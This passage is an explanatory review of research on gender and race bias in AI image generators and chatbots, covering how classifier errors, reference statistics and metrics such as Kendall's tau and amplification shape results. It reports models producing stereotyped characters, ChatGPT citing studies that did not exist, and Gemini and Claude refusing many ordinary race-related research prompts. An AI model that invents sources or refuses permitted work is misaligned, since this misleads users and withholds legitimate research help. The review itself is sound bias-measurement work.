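These figures aren't directly comparable because three of the tests used human labels as the correct answer, while Gadhia and colleagues used the gender in the prompt. In their test, a correct label would count as an error if the story didn't follow the prompt.

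An accurate classifier can still distort a small share. Let *p* be the true share of women, *a* the proportion of women the classifier labels correctly and *b* the proportion of men it labels correctly. Teo and colleagues give the share it will report on average:

reported share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

If 3% of the judges a generator depicts are women and the classifier is right 97% of the time for both sexes, the measured share of women will be 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.97 × 0.03 = 5.8%, nearly double the true share. Equal error rates pull every result towards an even split, which makes a strong skew look milder. Errors that are more common for one sex can shift results towards the other. If a classifier correctly identifies 99% of men but only 85% of women, the measured share of women among nurses will be 68% when the true share is 80%.

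Teo and colleagues tested this on thousands of hand-labelled generated faces. The classifier with 97% accuracy misjudged the share of women by about 5% of its value, equivalent to reporting 57% or 63% when the true share is 60%. Solving the formula for *p* corrects most of the error, and their version reduced it to 0.6%. The reported improvement from one earlier method for making generators fairer was only 2.35%, less than the error in measuring it.

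Labelling errors may have inflated the surplus of men that Gupta and Brown found in mostly female jobs, but by the same arithmetic they can't account for all of it. DeepFace labelled 42% of the people in their pictures of these jobs as women, while the real share is 81%. If the generators had matched the real share, DeepFace would have had to label nearly half the women in those pictures as men. A random check of 50 pictures from the whole study should then have turned up nine or ten mistakes, but the reviewer found two.

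A generated face has no actual sex or race, so researchers can't measure how accurately human raters classify it. Raters report how the person looks to them, and researchers can only check how often those reports agree.

Bloomberg's reporters measured skin tone, which is no substitute for race because each racial category in official statistics includes a wide range of tones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics's table for 2020 lists 73.7% of US maids and housekeeping cleaners as White and 46.1% as Hispanic or Latino, so at least 19.8% were both. The table doesn't include skin tone, so it provides no correct percentage of light-skinned maids for a set of pictures. Skin tone is better suited to comparing groups within a single generator's pictures, such as judges and prison inmates, because this doesn't require an outside figure.

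### The reference figure for "cleaner"

Choosing a reference figure is hard even for sex, which labour statistics record. Gupta and Brown's prompts included "cleaner", which matches two official occupations. They put women at about 29% of janitors and building cleaners and about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners, and used a weighted average of 46%.

That average looks too low. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics's table for 2020, women are 38.6% of about 2.04 million janitors and 88.3% of about 1.16 million maids, which gives a weighted average of 57%. A similar table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, also lists women as about 40% of janitors. The 29% may come partly from leaving out part-time workers, since women were 31% of janitors in FRED's series for full-time employees in 2024.

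The table below shows the gap for three of the generators under each reference figure. The GPT-image-1 column is based on only 20 pictures.

| Reference figure | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (8% women) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (20%) | GPT-image-1 (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janitors, Gupta and Brown: 29% | −21 | −9 | +6 |
| Janitors, 2020 table: 39% | −31 | −19 | −4 |
| Blend, Gupta and Brown: 46% | −38 | −26 | −11 |
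| Blend, 2020 table: 57% | −49 | −37 | −22 |
| Maids, Gupta and Brown: 89% | −81 | −69 | −54 |

Both Stable Diffusion versions show a smaller share of women than any of these figures, as Gupta and Brown point out for the lowest one. GPT-image-1 falls between the two figures for janitors and within six points of each, but it shows far too few women if the word means maids.

The choice of reference figure also determines whether the generator amplifies an imbalance or reverses it. If 46% of cleaners are women, men are a slight majority, and a generator that shows 8% women amplifies a real imbalance. If the figure is 57%, women are the majority, and the same pictures reverse the imbalance. Gupta and Brown list "cleaner" among their mostly female occupations, although by their own reference figure most cleaners are men.

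Other broad job titles also combine fields with very different shares of women. Gupta and Brown's figure of 48% women for "scientist" averages fields that range from physics, at about 20%, to psychology, at about 75%. The figure for judges is unreliable because, again, few were surveyed. The 2020 table lists women as 53.9% of judges and other judicial workers, compared with 34% in court records.

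### Three possible targets

Comparing a model's output with a reference figure shows where the output stands. A target is where someone thinks it should be, usually the makeup of the real workforce, an even split, or output that leaves gender or race unstated.

The argument for using the real workforce as the baseline is accuracy. If a model's images match it, someone who looks at a hundred generated judges will get a roughly correct idea of who works as a judge, and anyone can check the images against published statistics. The main objection is that those statistics partly reflect past exclusion, so a model that matches them keeps presenting the results of that exclusion as normal. The statistics also vary by country and go out of date.

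Much research on image generators uses an even split between groups as its target. Teo and colleagues, for example, treat a generator as fair if it produces men and women with equal probability. This target needs no labour statistics and doesn't pass on the effects of past hiring. But it misrepresents most occupations, and the result depends on how many groups the researcher counts. With five racial groups, each would get 20%, and with six, just under 17%, even if one group is ten times the size of another.

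Wang and Russakovsky suggest that software for describing photographs could avoid guessing gender by writing "person" instead of "man" or "woman", since very few uses require a guess. A chatbot can often do the same by writing "the judge". Leaving gender out of a portrait is much harder, and fiction would be odd if no character ever had a name or pronoun.

Many audits also give a model no credit for leaving gender out. Suppose 90 of 100 stories never reveal the judge's gender, nine have a male judge and one has a female judge. An audit that discards the 90, as Thaler and colleagues' method would, reports that 10% of the judges are women. That is correct for the ten remaining stories but poorly describes what readers would see. Reporting the number of discarded stories alongside the percentage would fix this.

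Researchers can use the workforce as a reference without wanting models to match it. Gadhia and colleagues say they don't treat labour statistics as a target. Wang and colleagues distinguish an "empirical" reference, which comes from data about the world, from an "ideal" one, which people set. They add that an accurate distribution can still contain harmful stereotypes. For example, a model might match the workforce by showing 34% of judges as women but describe all of those women as emotional.

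Wang and Russakovsky give the example of COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. COMPAS shows almost no amplification of the racial differences in its data. Yet among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly rates members of one racial group as high-risk much more often than members of the other. Zero amplification means only that the output matches the reference data, and arrest records have a long history of bias.

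### Summary statistics

Most audits cover many jobs and need to combine the results. For example, women hold roughly 10% of pilot jobs, 34% of judgeships and 90% of receptionist jobs. A hypothetical model shows women in 30% of its portrayals of pilots, 80% of judges and 99% of receptionists.

| | Real share of women | Model's share | Gap | Real distance from 50% | Model's distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
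| Pilot | 10% | 30% | +20 | 40 | 20 |
| Judge | 34% | 80% | +46 | 16 | 30 |
| Receptionist | 90% | 99% | +9 | 40 | 49 |
| Average | 45% | 70% | +25 | 32 | 33 |

The mean gap is the average of (model's share − reference figure) over all jobs. Here it is (20 + 46 + 9)/3 = +25 percentage points, so the model's shares are far too high on average. But the mean gap can hide stereotypes, because positive and negative gaps cancel out. In Contreras's test, Runway's Gen-4 showed women in 4% of its pictures of mostly male jobs, where they hold 19% of the posts, and in 96% of its pictures of mostly female jobs, where they hold 83%. The gaps are −15 and +13, so their mean is −1, which is close to zero even though the model exaggerated both stereotypes.

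Distance from an even split ignores direction. Researchers often calculate it as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. With two groups and an even split as the reference, this is the difference between women's share and 50%. A job with 20% women and a job with 80% women both score 30 percentage points.

In the table, the model portrays judges as overwhelmingly female, though most are men. But the average distance barely changes, from 32 points in reality to 33 in the model, so that average alone would make the model's portrayal of the workforce look accurate.

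This statistic can also make an inaccurate portrayal look unbiased. In the training text that Thaler and colleagues examined, the average distance was 0.37 (37 points) for construction jobs and 0.01 for healthcare support jobs. The text appears almost free of bias about healthcare support, but women hold 85% of those jobs in the 2020 labour table, so an even split understates their share by roughly 35 points.

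Kendall's tau measures agreement on ordering. The researcher takes every possible pair of jobs and checks whether the model and the reference agree on which of the two has more women:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 if the two orderings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The imaginary model puts receptionists above judges and judges above pilots, as in reality. All three pairs agree, so tau is 3/3 = 1, even though the level is 25 points off. If the model had swapped judges and receptionists, one pair would disagree and tau would fall to (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

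Real models can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. Chen and colleagues found that men's share in Gemini 1.5 Pro's output was 18 percentage points below their share of the US workforce, with a tau of 0.34. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B had a larger gap, at 29 points, but its ordering was closer to the workforce's, with a tau of 0.56.

Because tau uses only the order, it also allows comparisons with figures that aren't shares. Chen and colleagues compared their stories with an older survey in which people rated how male or female each job seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. They also converted the ratings to percentages and calculated gaps. This is more doubtful, because someone who rates plumbers a 6 isn't necessarily estimating that 83% of them are men.

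### Amplification of the training data

A measure of how much a model strengthens stereotypes has to count a gap as positive when it is in the direction the job already leans, and negative when it is in the opposite direction. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced such a measure for software that identifies the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Among the training photographs of cooking, 66% showed a woman. When the software labelled new photographs, it identified the cook as a woman in 84% of the cooking scenes, an amplification of 18 percentage points.

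For each activity, the measure takes the group with more than half of the training examples and subtracts that group's share of the training data from its share of the output. It then averages these differences. The average across 212 activities was about 5 percentage points. "Serving" had one of the larger changes, with men's share falling from 40% in the training data to 12% in the output.

With the real shares in place of training data, the calculation gives −20 for the pilots, −46 for the judges and +9 for the receptionists, an average of −19. By this measure the model weakens stereotypes overall, mostly because the reversal for judges counts as a large reduction.

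Some studies use "amplification" for a simpler subtraction. For every job, whether it leans male or female, Thaler and colleagues subtract women's share in the training text from women's share in the output. A positive result means women's share is higher in the output, which would weaken the stereotype in most of their 220 occupations.

Wang and Russakovsky found three flaws in Zhao and colleagues' measure. One is that it can give very different scores to the same number of errors in the direction of a stereotype. For example, if 40 of 50 women and ten of 50 men in a set of photographs are painting, women are 80% of the painters. If the software misses the ten male painters, women's share rises to 40/40, an amplification of 20 points. If it instead labels the ten other women as painters, their share rises to 50/60, an amplification of only 3 points.

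Another flaw appears when one group is more common throughout the data. In one of the photograph collections, men were about 71% of the people but appeared in only 56% of the pictures with ovens, so ovens were linked with women. The measure treats ovens as male because 56% is more than half. When the software strengthened the link with women by showing even fewer men with ovens, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

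The remaining flaw is that the measure can't show whether the software is guessing a person's sex from the object or the object from the person's sex. For example, men's share among people with keyboards rose from 70% to 83% in the software's output. The software too often labeled people near keyboards as men, but it didn't detect too many keyboards near men.

Their directional measure addresses all three. For each group *A* and task *T*, it calculates one of two changes:

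- From task to group: P(model says *A* | *T*) − P(*A* | *T*)
- From group to task: P(model says *T* | *A*) − P(*T* | *A*)

P(*A* | *T*) is the share of *A* among cases of *T*. The change keeps its sign if *A* and *T* occur together in the training data more often than by chance (P(*A*, *T*) > P(*A*) × P(*T*)). Otherwise its sign flips. The score is the average over all pairs. Bloomberg's judge test corresponds to the task-to-group direction, since the prompt named the job and the generator supplied the sex. Asking for "a woman at work" and counting the jobs would test the other direction.

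Wang and Russakovsky also found that much of what Zhao and colleagues had measured came from the software labelling too many people as men overall. It labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off for labelling someone a man so that the overall share was correct, the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' remedy had only reduced it to 0.021.

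The directional measure still needs a reference, and the researcher has to supply one when a sentence, such as "The [blank] went on a walk", has no correct answer. Wang and Russakovsky scored a single set of completions from FitBERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, against several references. The task-to-group score indicated clear amplification (+0.137) against an even split between "he" and "she", slight amplification (+0.037) against how often jobs and pronouns appear together in Wikipedia, and a reduction (−0.125) against US labour statistics.

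Later measures have problems of their own. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) reports that one earlier measure for image captions gives inconsistent scores depending on the program that converts sentences into numbers. *DPA* (2024) tested the directional measure on simulated data. When the training data was balanced, the score stayed at zero however skewed the model's output became, because there was no existing skew to amplify. Anyone who scores output against an even split therefore has to decide separately which direction counts as the stereotype.

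## What chatbots write about workers: gender and occupation

Image generators mostly show too few women at work. When asked for a story about a worker, chatbots from 2024 and early 2025 mostly made the character a woman too often compared with the US workforce. They still put the most women in jobs that people think of as women's work. Older language models favoured men, and some tests find that recent chatbots still do, so the result depends heavily on both the model and the task.

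### GPT-2 and the US workforce

*Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) tested the smallest version of GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019, because that version was the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face in May 2021. GPT-2 had to finish sentences beginning "The man works as a" or "The woman works as a". Some prompts added a religion, ethnicity, sexuality or political affiliation, and others began with a first name instead. Unlike Bloomberg's prompts, these gave the sex and left GPT-2 to supply the job. The study collected 396,000 completions.

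GPT-2 gave women a narrower range of jobs than men. With the plain prompts, eight jobs accounted for half the completions about women, while it took 16 to account for half of those about men. The five most common jobs for women were waitress, nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher, which made up 41% of completions about women. In US labour statistics for 2019, the five largest occupations for women employed 17% of working women. For men, the top five jobs made up 24% of completions, compared with 14% of workers in the labour statistics. GPT-2 therefore concentrated both sexes in too few jobs, but women much more than men.

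At the level of individual jobs, however, GPT-2 generally understated the divide between men's and women's work. Kirk and colleagues matched 44 of GPT-2's 50 most frequent jobs with official occupations and estimated the share of women GPT-2 gave each one, adjusting for the size of each group in the real workforce. GPT-2's share was on average 8.7 percentage points too high in jobs where women hold less than a quarter of the posts, and 6.5 points too low where they hold more than three quarters. Exceptions included bus drivers, where GPT-2's share of women was too low, and social workers, where it was too high.

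Both results can be true because GPT-2 gave a few familiar jobs to too many people, both men and women. For example, "waiter" was the third most common job for men, so GPT-2 could give restaurant jobs to far too many women without making restaurant workers exclusively female. GPT-2 therefore amplified stereotypes about which jobs women have, but mostly not stereotypes about who does a given job.

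### Pronoun puzzles

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested four unnamed language models published that year. They asked the models about sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", in which "she" could be either person. They wrote 15 such sentences, each pairing a job that people tend to see as male with one they tend to see as female. Swapping the pronoun and the order of the jobs gave 60 versions, and each model answered every version three times.

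The models showed bias when the sentence didn't make clear which worker a pronoun referred to. They were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". They noted the ambiguity in only 5% of their answers. Yet they were able to follow such sentences. When names were added, as in "John, the nurse", the models identified the right person at least 97% of the time, even if the names went against the stereotype.

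The models' explanations did not show how they had chosen their answers. In two sentences that differed only in the pronoun, one model took "he" to be the professor and "she" to be the teaching assistant. Its explanation for both answers was that the pronoun referred to the closest noun.

Kotek and colleagues also compared the models' choices with US labour statistics and with people's ratings of jobs as male or female, taken from the 2003 survey that Chen and colleagues also used. For "he", the choices correlated more closely with the ratings (Kendall's tau of 0.67) than with the workforce (0.50). For "she", the figures were 0.49 and 0.46, too close to tell apart with only 30 jobs. The researchers had also chosen jobs that people rated as strongly male or female, which may have favoured the ratings in this comparison. The finding that models follow people's beliefs more closely than the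 actual workforce is therefore reasonably well supported for "he" but not for "she".

### Stories from ten chatbots

Chen and colleagues covered far more jobs, asking each of ten models for 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations, or 7,950 per model. The models were Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, four versions of Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All ten came out between early 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers used their default settings.

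Women made up about 65% to just over 80% of the main characters, depending on the model. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the occupations, while at least 80% were men in only five.

The typical occupation was skewed even further toward women than those counts suggest. For every model, the median share of men across the 106 occupations was below 20%, compared with 47% in the US workforce. Each model therefore made at least 80% of the characters women in more than half of the occupations. The 35 occupations are presumably those where all ten models did so.

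The table shows each model's average gap for women and how closely its ordering of occupations matches the workforce and people's ratings in the 2003 survey.

| Model | Gap for women, in points | Tau with US workforce | Tau with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +20 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +14 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +28 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +17 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
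| GPT-4o mini | +22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | +19 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +23 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | +29 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +18 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +20 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

A tau of 0.54 means that GPT-4o's output matches the workforce on which of two jobs has more women in about 77% of pairs, ignoring ties. The models raised the number of women in almost every job but mostly preserved the ranking of jobs by how many women they have. Jobs that people associate with women became almost entirely female, many fairly balanced jobs became mostly female, and a few jobs stayed male.

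All ten models agreed more closely with the ratings than with the workforce, but this is weaker evidence than ten separate results would be, because every comparison uses the same jobs and the same survey. The comparison also favours the survey because the labour statistics are less detailed. For example, they have one figure for "writers and authors", while the survey rated writers and authors separately, so only the survey can rank one above the other. GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings was only 0.03 higher than its agreement with the workforce. The models' ordering of jobs clearly resembles stereotypes, but it is less clear that the models followed beliefs rather than the real workforce.

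Chen and colleagues suspected that post-training was responsible for the surplus of women, so they also tested GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which never went through post-training. It made the main character a man in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than GPT-4o, five years older and trained on different text, and any of these differences could contribute to the gap. Thaler and colleagues ran a better test by comparing versions of OLMo before and after post-training, and their results also suggest that post-training is responsible.

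### Lawyers and judges

The chatbots in this study often portrayed lawyers as mostly women, reversing the profession's gender skew rather than amplifying it. Chen and colleagues give this as an example of a balanced or slightly male job that the models portrayed as mostly female.

The study's discussion gives no separate percentage for judges. If judges were like the typical occupation in the study, at least 60 of a chatbot's 75 stories about a judge would have a female main character, compared with about 26 if the stories matched the real share of judges who are women, 34%. The true number could well be lower than 60, because the models still wrote about women less often in jobs stereotyped as male, and people may see judges as more male than the typical job. Still, a chatbot that makes most lawyers women is unlikely to make only 3% of judges women, as Stable Diffusion did in Bloomberg's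 test.

The older pronoun puzzles also included a lawyer, but the result was different. "Defense attorney" was one of 11 jobs that the four models from 2023 readily chose for "he" but not for "she". The sentence paired the attorney with a paralegal, so the models were choosing which of the two was the woman, not estimating how many attorneys are women. Neither experiment supports the common claim that chatbots portray almost all judges as men.

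### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have used different prompts and found the same surplus of women. For *GenderBench*, Pikuliak (2025) ran 14 kinds of test on 12 models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. He queried the commercial models in March 2025. When he asked for character profiles of people in various jobs, the models wrote too many women, and most of the men they wrote had stereotypically male jobs.

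On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, the models scored between 0.57 and 0.84 for matching characters' sex to stereotypes about their jobs. They did much better on some of Pikuliak's other tests. For example, they scored no higher than 0.02 for using different vocabulary about men and women in business documents such as reference letters. The scores measure different things, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Pikuliak suggests that post-training deals with individual answers and usually ignores patterns across many of them. A developer who looks at a single profile of a female nurse will see nothing to correct, even if all the model's nurses are women.

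Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, looked at pronouns instead of names. They gave 22 models short prompts such as "My friend is a doctor" and recorded the pronouns that followed. Of the 80 occupations, 40 were mostly male and 40 mostly female, so a realistic model should have used "he" and "she" about equally. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, tested in May 2025, used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. Meta's Llama 4 also used "she" much more often than "he", while Alibaba's Qwen 3 used the two fairly evenly.

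Which gender a chatbot favoured could also vary by model in tests with more constrained answers. *Hire Me or Not?* (2025), which built 73,500 prompts from an official classification of occupations, found signs that GPT-4o mini favoured women. OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 70B differed from each other in their preferences. All the models it tested still showed human-like stereotypes.

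*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of students who write with a language model's help, examined career essays that a model had written about men and women. With a neutral prompt, the model gave both sexes stereotypically male content, emphasizing ambition and competence, and only 35% of the essays recommended a job that fitted the stereotype for the person's sex. With a deliberately biased prompt, that figure rose to 74%, and almost 94% of the essays about women recommended a stereotypically female job. A model can therefore treat men and women alike and still be unbalanced, if it portrays everyone as a stereotypical man.

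Developers have since replaced most of the commercial chatbots in these studies. The figures are for models from 2024 and 2025, and those for newer models could be higher or lower.

### How chatbots describe the workers

A chatbot could get the number of women right and still describe them differently from men. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) tested this with résumés. In June 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most prompts included one of 32 names, 16 female and 16 male, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest.

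For the same occupation, applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently, and had 0.9 years less experience. According to US census data, there is no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. The model therefore introduced an age gap instead of exaggerating a real one, so this is not amplification by the definition used here.

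The supplied names don't explain the difference. In another set of résumés, the researchers let the model choose the applicant's name and gender, and the men were still 1.3 years older. The gap is small, but far too consistent across tens of thousands of résumés to be due to chance. The model also scored older men's résumés highest.

Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025), in *Job Unfair*, used looser prompts. They gave nine open models the start of a sentence, such as "they are a kitchen helper and they are", and also used versions with "he" and "she". The models were Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B and base and post-trained versions of Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024. The researchers labelled 4,500 of the English and Italian completions by hand.

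More than a fifth of the English completions about men and women moved from the job to the person's private life, as in "She is a finance manager and she is married to a doctor." This happened slightly more often with women (23%) than with men (21%). Physical appearance was the topic of 4% of the completions about women and 1% of those about men. Nearly all the models also wrote more about women's warmth and how they got on with others than about their ambition and competence.

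Post-training changed some of the words most distinctive of completions about women. In the base models, these included "mother", "wife" and "beautiful". In the post-trained versions, family words such as "mother" mostly dropped off the list, and words such as "dedication" and "pioneer" appeared. But "woman" remained one of the most distinctive words for women in nearly every model, while the lists for men featured "person" and not "man". Casula and colleagues take this as a sign that the models treat men as the default.

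Post-training made the English descriptions of women more assertive but the Italian ones less assertive. The models also assigned the wrong gender in 36.6% of the Italian completions, compared with 0.33% of the English ones. This is partly because Italian marks gender on most job titles, so a model has many more chances to make a mistake. But the models never misgendered a man. When they misgendered a woman or a person of unstated gender, they usually described that person as a man.

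### Why the tests disagree

The tests leave different things for the model to decide. Only some of them can directly show whether it writes about too many women.

| Task | What the prompt states | What the model supplies | Shows the overall share of women? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The woman works as a" (Kirk and colleagues) | Sex | Job | No |
| Pronoun puzzle (Kotek and colleagues) | Two jobs and a pronoun | The person the pronoun refers to | Only indirectly |
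| Story (Chen and colleagues) | Job | A named character | Yes |
| Résumé for a named applicant (Guilbeault and colleagues) | Job and name | Age and experience | No |
| "She is a kitchen helper and she is" (Casula and colleagues) | Job and pronoun | A description | No |

This helps explain why GPT-2 looked fairly balanced in 2021 but strongly male in the later story test. The two experiments used different sizes of GPT-2, but the prompts also mattered. Kirk and colleagues wrote as many prompts about women as about men, so their test could not detect any general tendency to favor men.

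Pronoun puzzles can hide a surplus of women in a similar way. Suppose a chatbot makes 80% of its doctors and 99% of its nurses women. Men are then 20% of its doctors and 1% of its nurses. If the chatbot follows those proportions and nothing else in a sentence favours either person, it will take "he" to mean the doctor about 95% of the time (20/21). A second chatbot that makes only 20% of its doctors and 90% of its nurses women will do so about 89% of the time (80/90). Their answers would look similarly stereotyped, even though most doctors would be women in the first chatbot's stories and men in the second's.

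That can't be the whole explanation, because two tests that leave the sex unspecified can still give different results for the same model. GPT-4o wrote too many women in Chen and colleagues' stories. But in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, Sabir and Sharma (2025) had it complete sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by" with "him" or "her". Across 837 sentences, the split was 72% "him" and 27% "her".

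The wording of the sentences may explain part of the difference. The person who crafted the recipe could be someone other than the chef, so the pronoun may not show which gender the model associates with chefs. The two studies also used different jobs and different tasks. Inventing a character with a full name differs from completing a sentence with one word, so a pattern that post-training produces in stories may not appear when models fill in blanks. Neither study tested these explanations.

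The gender balance also changed with the task for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both models' stories featured far more women than men, but Shan and colleagues found that the models used "he" and "she" fairly evenly when writing about a friend's job.

Which test matters more depends on what people use the chatbot for. Lum, Anthis and colleagues argue in *Bias in Language Models* (2025) for moving beyond "trick tests" that examine short answers, because people increasingly want long texts for real tasks. By that standard, stories and résumés are better evidence of what readers will see. The puzzles are more relevant to translation, where a chatbot may have to decide who a pronoun refers to before choosing the right form of a job title.

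## What chatbots write about race, poverty and illness

The claim that AI shows no White people on welfare is based on AI-generated images. No published study seems to have tested it directly in text, for food stamps or any other benefit. A simple test would be to ask a chatbot for a few hundred descriptions of a food stamp recipient, require each one to state the person's race, and compare the counts with official figures.

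Psychologists have run a similar test on people. Association for Psychological Science's *Image of ‘Typical’ Welfare Recipient Linked With Racial Stereotypes* describes an experiment in which participants saw 400 pairs of faces and chose the face in each pair that looked more like a welfare recipient. The instructions didn't mention race, but two groups made very similar choices. The stereotype also circulates online. *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (2025) quotes a tweet claiming that "only Black people are on welfare", although 44% of Americans in poverty are White. A chatbot could easily have learned this stereotype, but researchers have to examine its output to find out whether it did.

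ideas42, a behavioural science non-profit, did ask ChatGPT about food stamps, though informally. ChatGPT first answered, correctly, that welfare fraud is uncommon. When the questions turned to New York City, it cited studies linking fraud to neighbourhoods with many illegal immigrants. The studies did not exist. That is a stereotype about immigrants, but the answers described no individual recipients, so there was no one to count.

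### Stories about people in need

The closest evidence comes from stories in *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024), which collected 500,000 short texts in late 2023 from five models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Half the prompts treated the characters as equals, and the other half put one character in a stronger position than another, such as a doctor with a patient. One of the 15 workplace prompts asked for a story about an American social worker who finds community resources for "a client in need".

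The prompts never mentioned race, so the researchers inferred it from first names, mainly using Florida voter records. For example, 73.4% of the people called Jamal in their data are Black, so each Jamal counted as 0.734 of a Black character. The table shows how often some common names appeared in the workplace stories across all five models.

| Name | Largest racial group with the name | Equal footing | Stronger position | Weaker position |
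|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | White (88.0%) | 11,307 | 9,659 | 2,872 |
| Sarah | White (74.9%) | 8,731 | 6,822 | 5,193 |
| Maria | Hispanic (72.3%) | 696 | 333 | 4,087 |
| Juan | Hispanic (86.9%) | 4 | 0 | 186 |
| Priya | Asian (68.2%) | 0 | 0 | 490 |
| Jamal | Black (73.4%) | 1 | 1 | 154 |

Characters named Jamal were in the weaker position 154 times and in the stronger one once. The exact ratio is unreliable, because a second Jamal in a stronger position would have halved it, but the names Maria, Juan and Priya show the same pattern. The stories gave authority mostly to characters with typically White names.

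The language models did not, however, make everyone in need Black or Hispanic. Sarah was the most common of these names in the weaker position too, with 5,193 appearances. When the characters were on an equal footing, between 71% and 84% of them were White, depending on the model and topic, compared with 59% of the US population. Stable Diffusion XL, by contrast, showed only non-White people in its pictures for social services.

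These counts combine 15 occupations, so the social worker's clients could differ from the rest. In one story, Claude 2.0 wrote about a social worker who gets free groceries for Jamal, an unemployed father of three. The researchers picked that story because of his name, so it doesn't show how often the clients were Black. But Shieh and colleagues have published their data, which should include 5,000 stories from the social worker prompt. Counting the clients' names would be an easy way to get a first estimate.

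### Guessing where people go

Other researchers have started from a person's race and asked the model to guess something connected with wealth. Wu and Wang (2024), in *Popular LLMs Amplify Race and Gender Disparities in Human Mobility*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a first name and four places, and asked which place the person had most likely visited. Two places, such as a resort or an art gallery, suggested wealth. The other two suggested poverty and came from a list of four: a soup kitchen, a public assistance office, a thrift store and a public transportation hub.

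When the prompt gave only a person's name, GPT-4o chose a place associated with wealth 96.8% of the time and never chose one associated with poverty. When the prompt also stated the person's race and sex, the model chose a wealthy place for 95.2% of White men and 93.0% of Asian men, but only 32.9% of Black men. The figure was about 49% for Black women and for Hispanic people of either sex. An audit that used only names would have missed nearly all of these differences.

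The contrast was even larger when GPT-4o had to divide four places between two people. Black men paired with White people got 48.0% of the wealthy places when the prompt gave only names, but 0.5% when it stated race.

Wu and Wang measured how likely GPT-4o was to associate a Black or White person with poverty. The food stamp claim is about the share of poor people who are Black or White, which also depends on the size of each group. Averaged over men and women, GPT-4o assigned about 5% of White people and 59% of Black people to places associated with poverty. In the census figures that Shieh and colleagues use, 59.3% of the US population is White and 13.5% is Black. Among 1,000 Americans, GPT-4o would therefore assign about 28 White people and 80 Black people to those places, so White people would make up 26% of the Black and White people there.

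Among food stamp recipients who are Black or White, 58% are White according to the Agriculture Department's 2023 figures, and 70% according to the Census survey that the Washington Post used. GPT-4o's guesses imply that about one in four is White, which is far too few, though not none. The comparison is rough, because people who use a thrift store or a bus station don't necessarily receive benefits, and a model asked to describe a recipient may produce a different mix.

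Refusals make the other two models' results harder to interpret. In this part of the experiment, Gemini refused 87.5% of the questions about Black people and Claude refused 37.5%, while GPT-4o refused fewer than 0.5%. Wu and Wang left refusals out of their analysis, so Gemini's results for Black people come from one question in eight. Those answers were extremely skewed, but most users who asked such a question would have seen a refusal.

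### Profiles and social class

Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command R+ write profiles that gave a person's politics, religion, sexual orientation, occupation and socioeconomic status. The prompt either stated the person's race or gave a name associated with that race. Each model wrote 50 profiles per racial group for each kind of prompt.

When the prompts gave only names, Claude portrayed 12% of Black people as lower-class (six of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 24%), compared with 4% of White people (two of 50, about 1% to 13%) and none in the other groups. If Claude had treated Black and White people alike, a difference at least this large would have appeared by chance about 27% of the time. When the prompts stated race, Claude refused every request about White people and Black men. It portrayed 42% of the Black people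 it did describe as upper-class, more than in any other group it described, but there is no White figure to compare this with.

GPT-4o mini did not refuse any requests, so its results are easier to interpret. The table shows how many people it portrayed as lower-class. The last column gives the US figures implied by the effect sizes that Wang and colleagues report.

| Group | Name only | Race stated | US reference figure |
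|---|---|---|---|
| White | 44% | 0% | 24% |
| Black | 50% | 14% | 45% |
| Hispanic | 46% | 38% | 43% |
| Asian | 28% | 0% | 24% |

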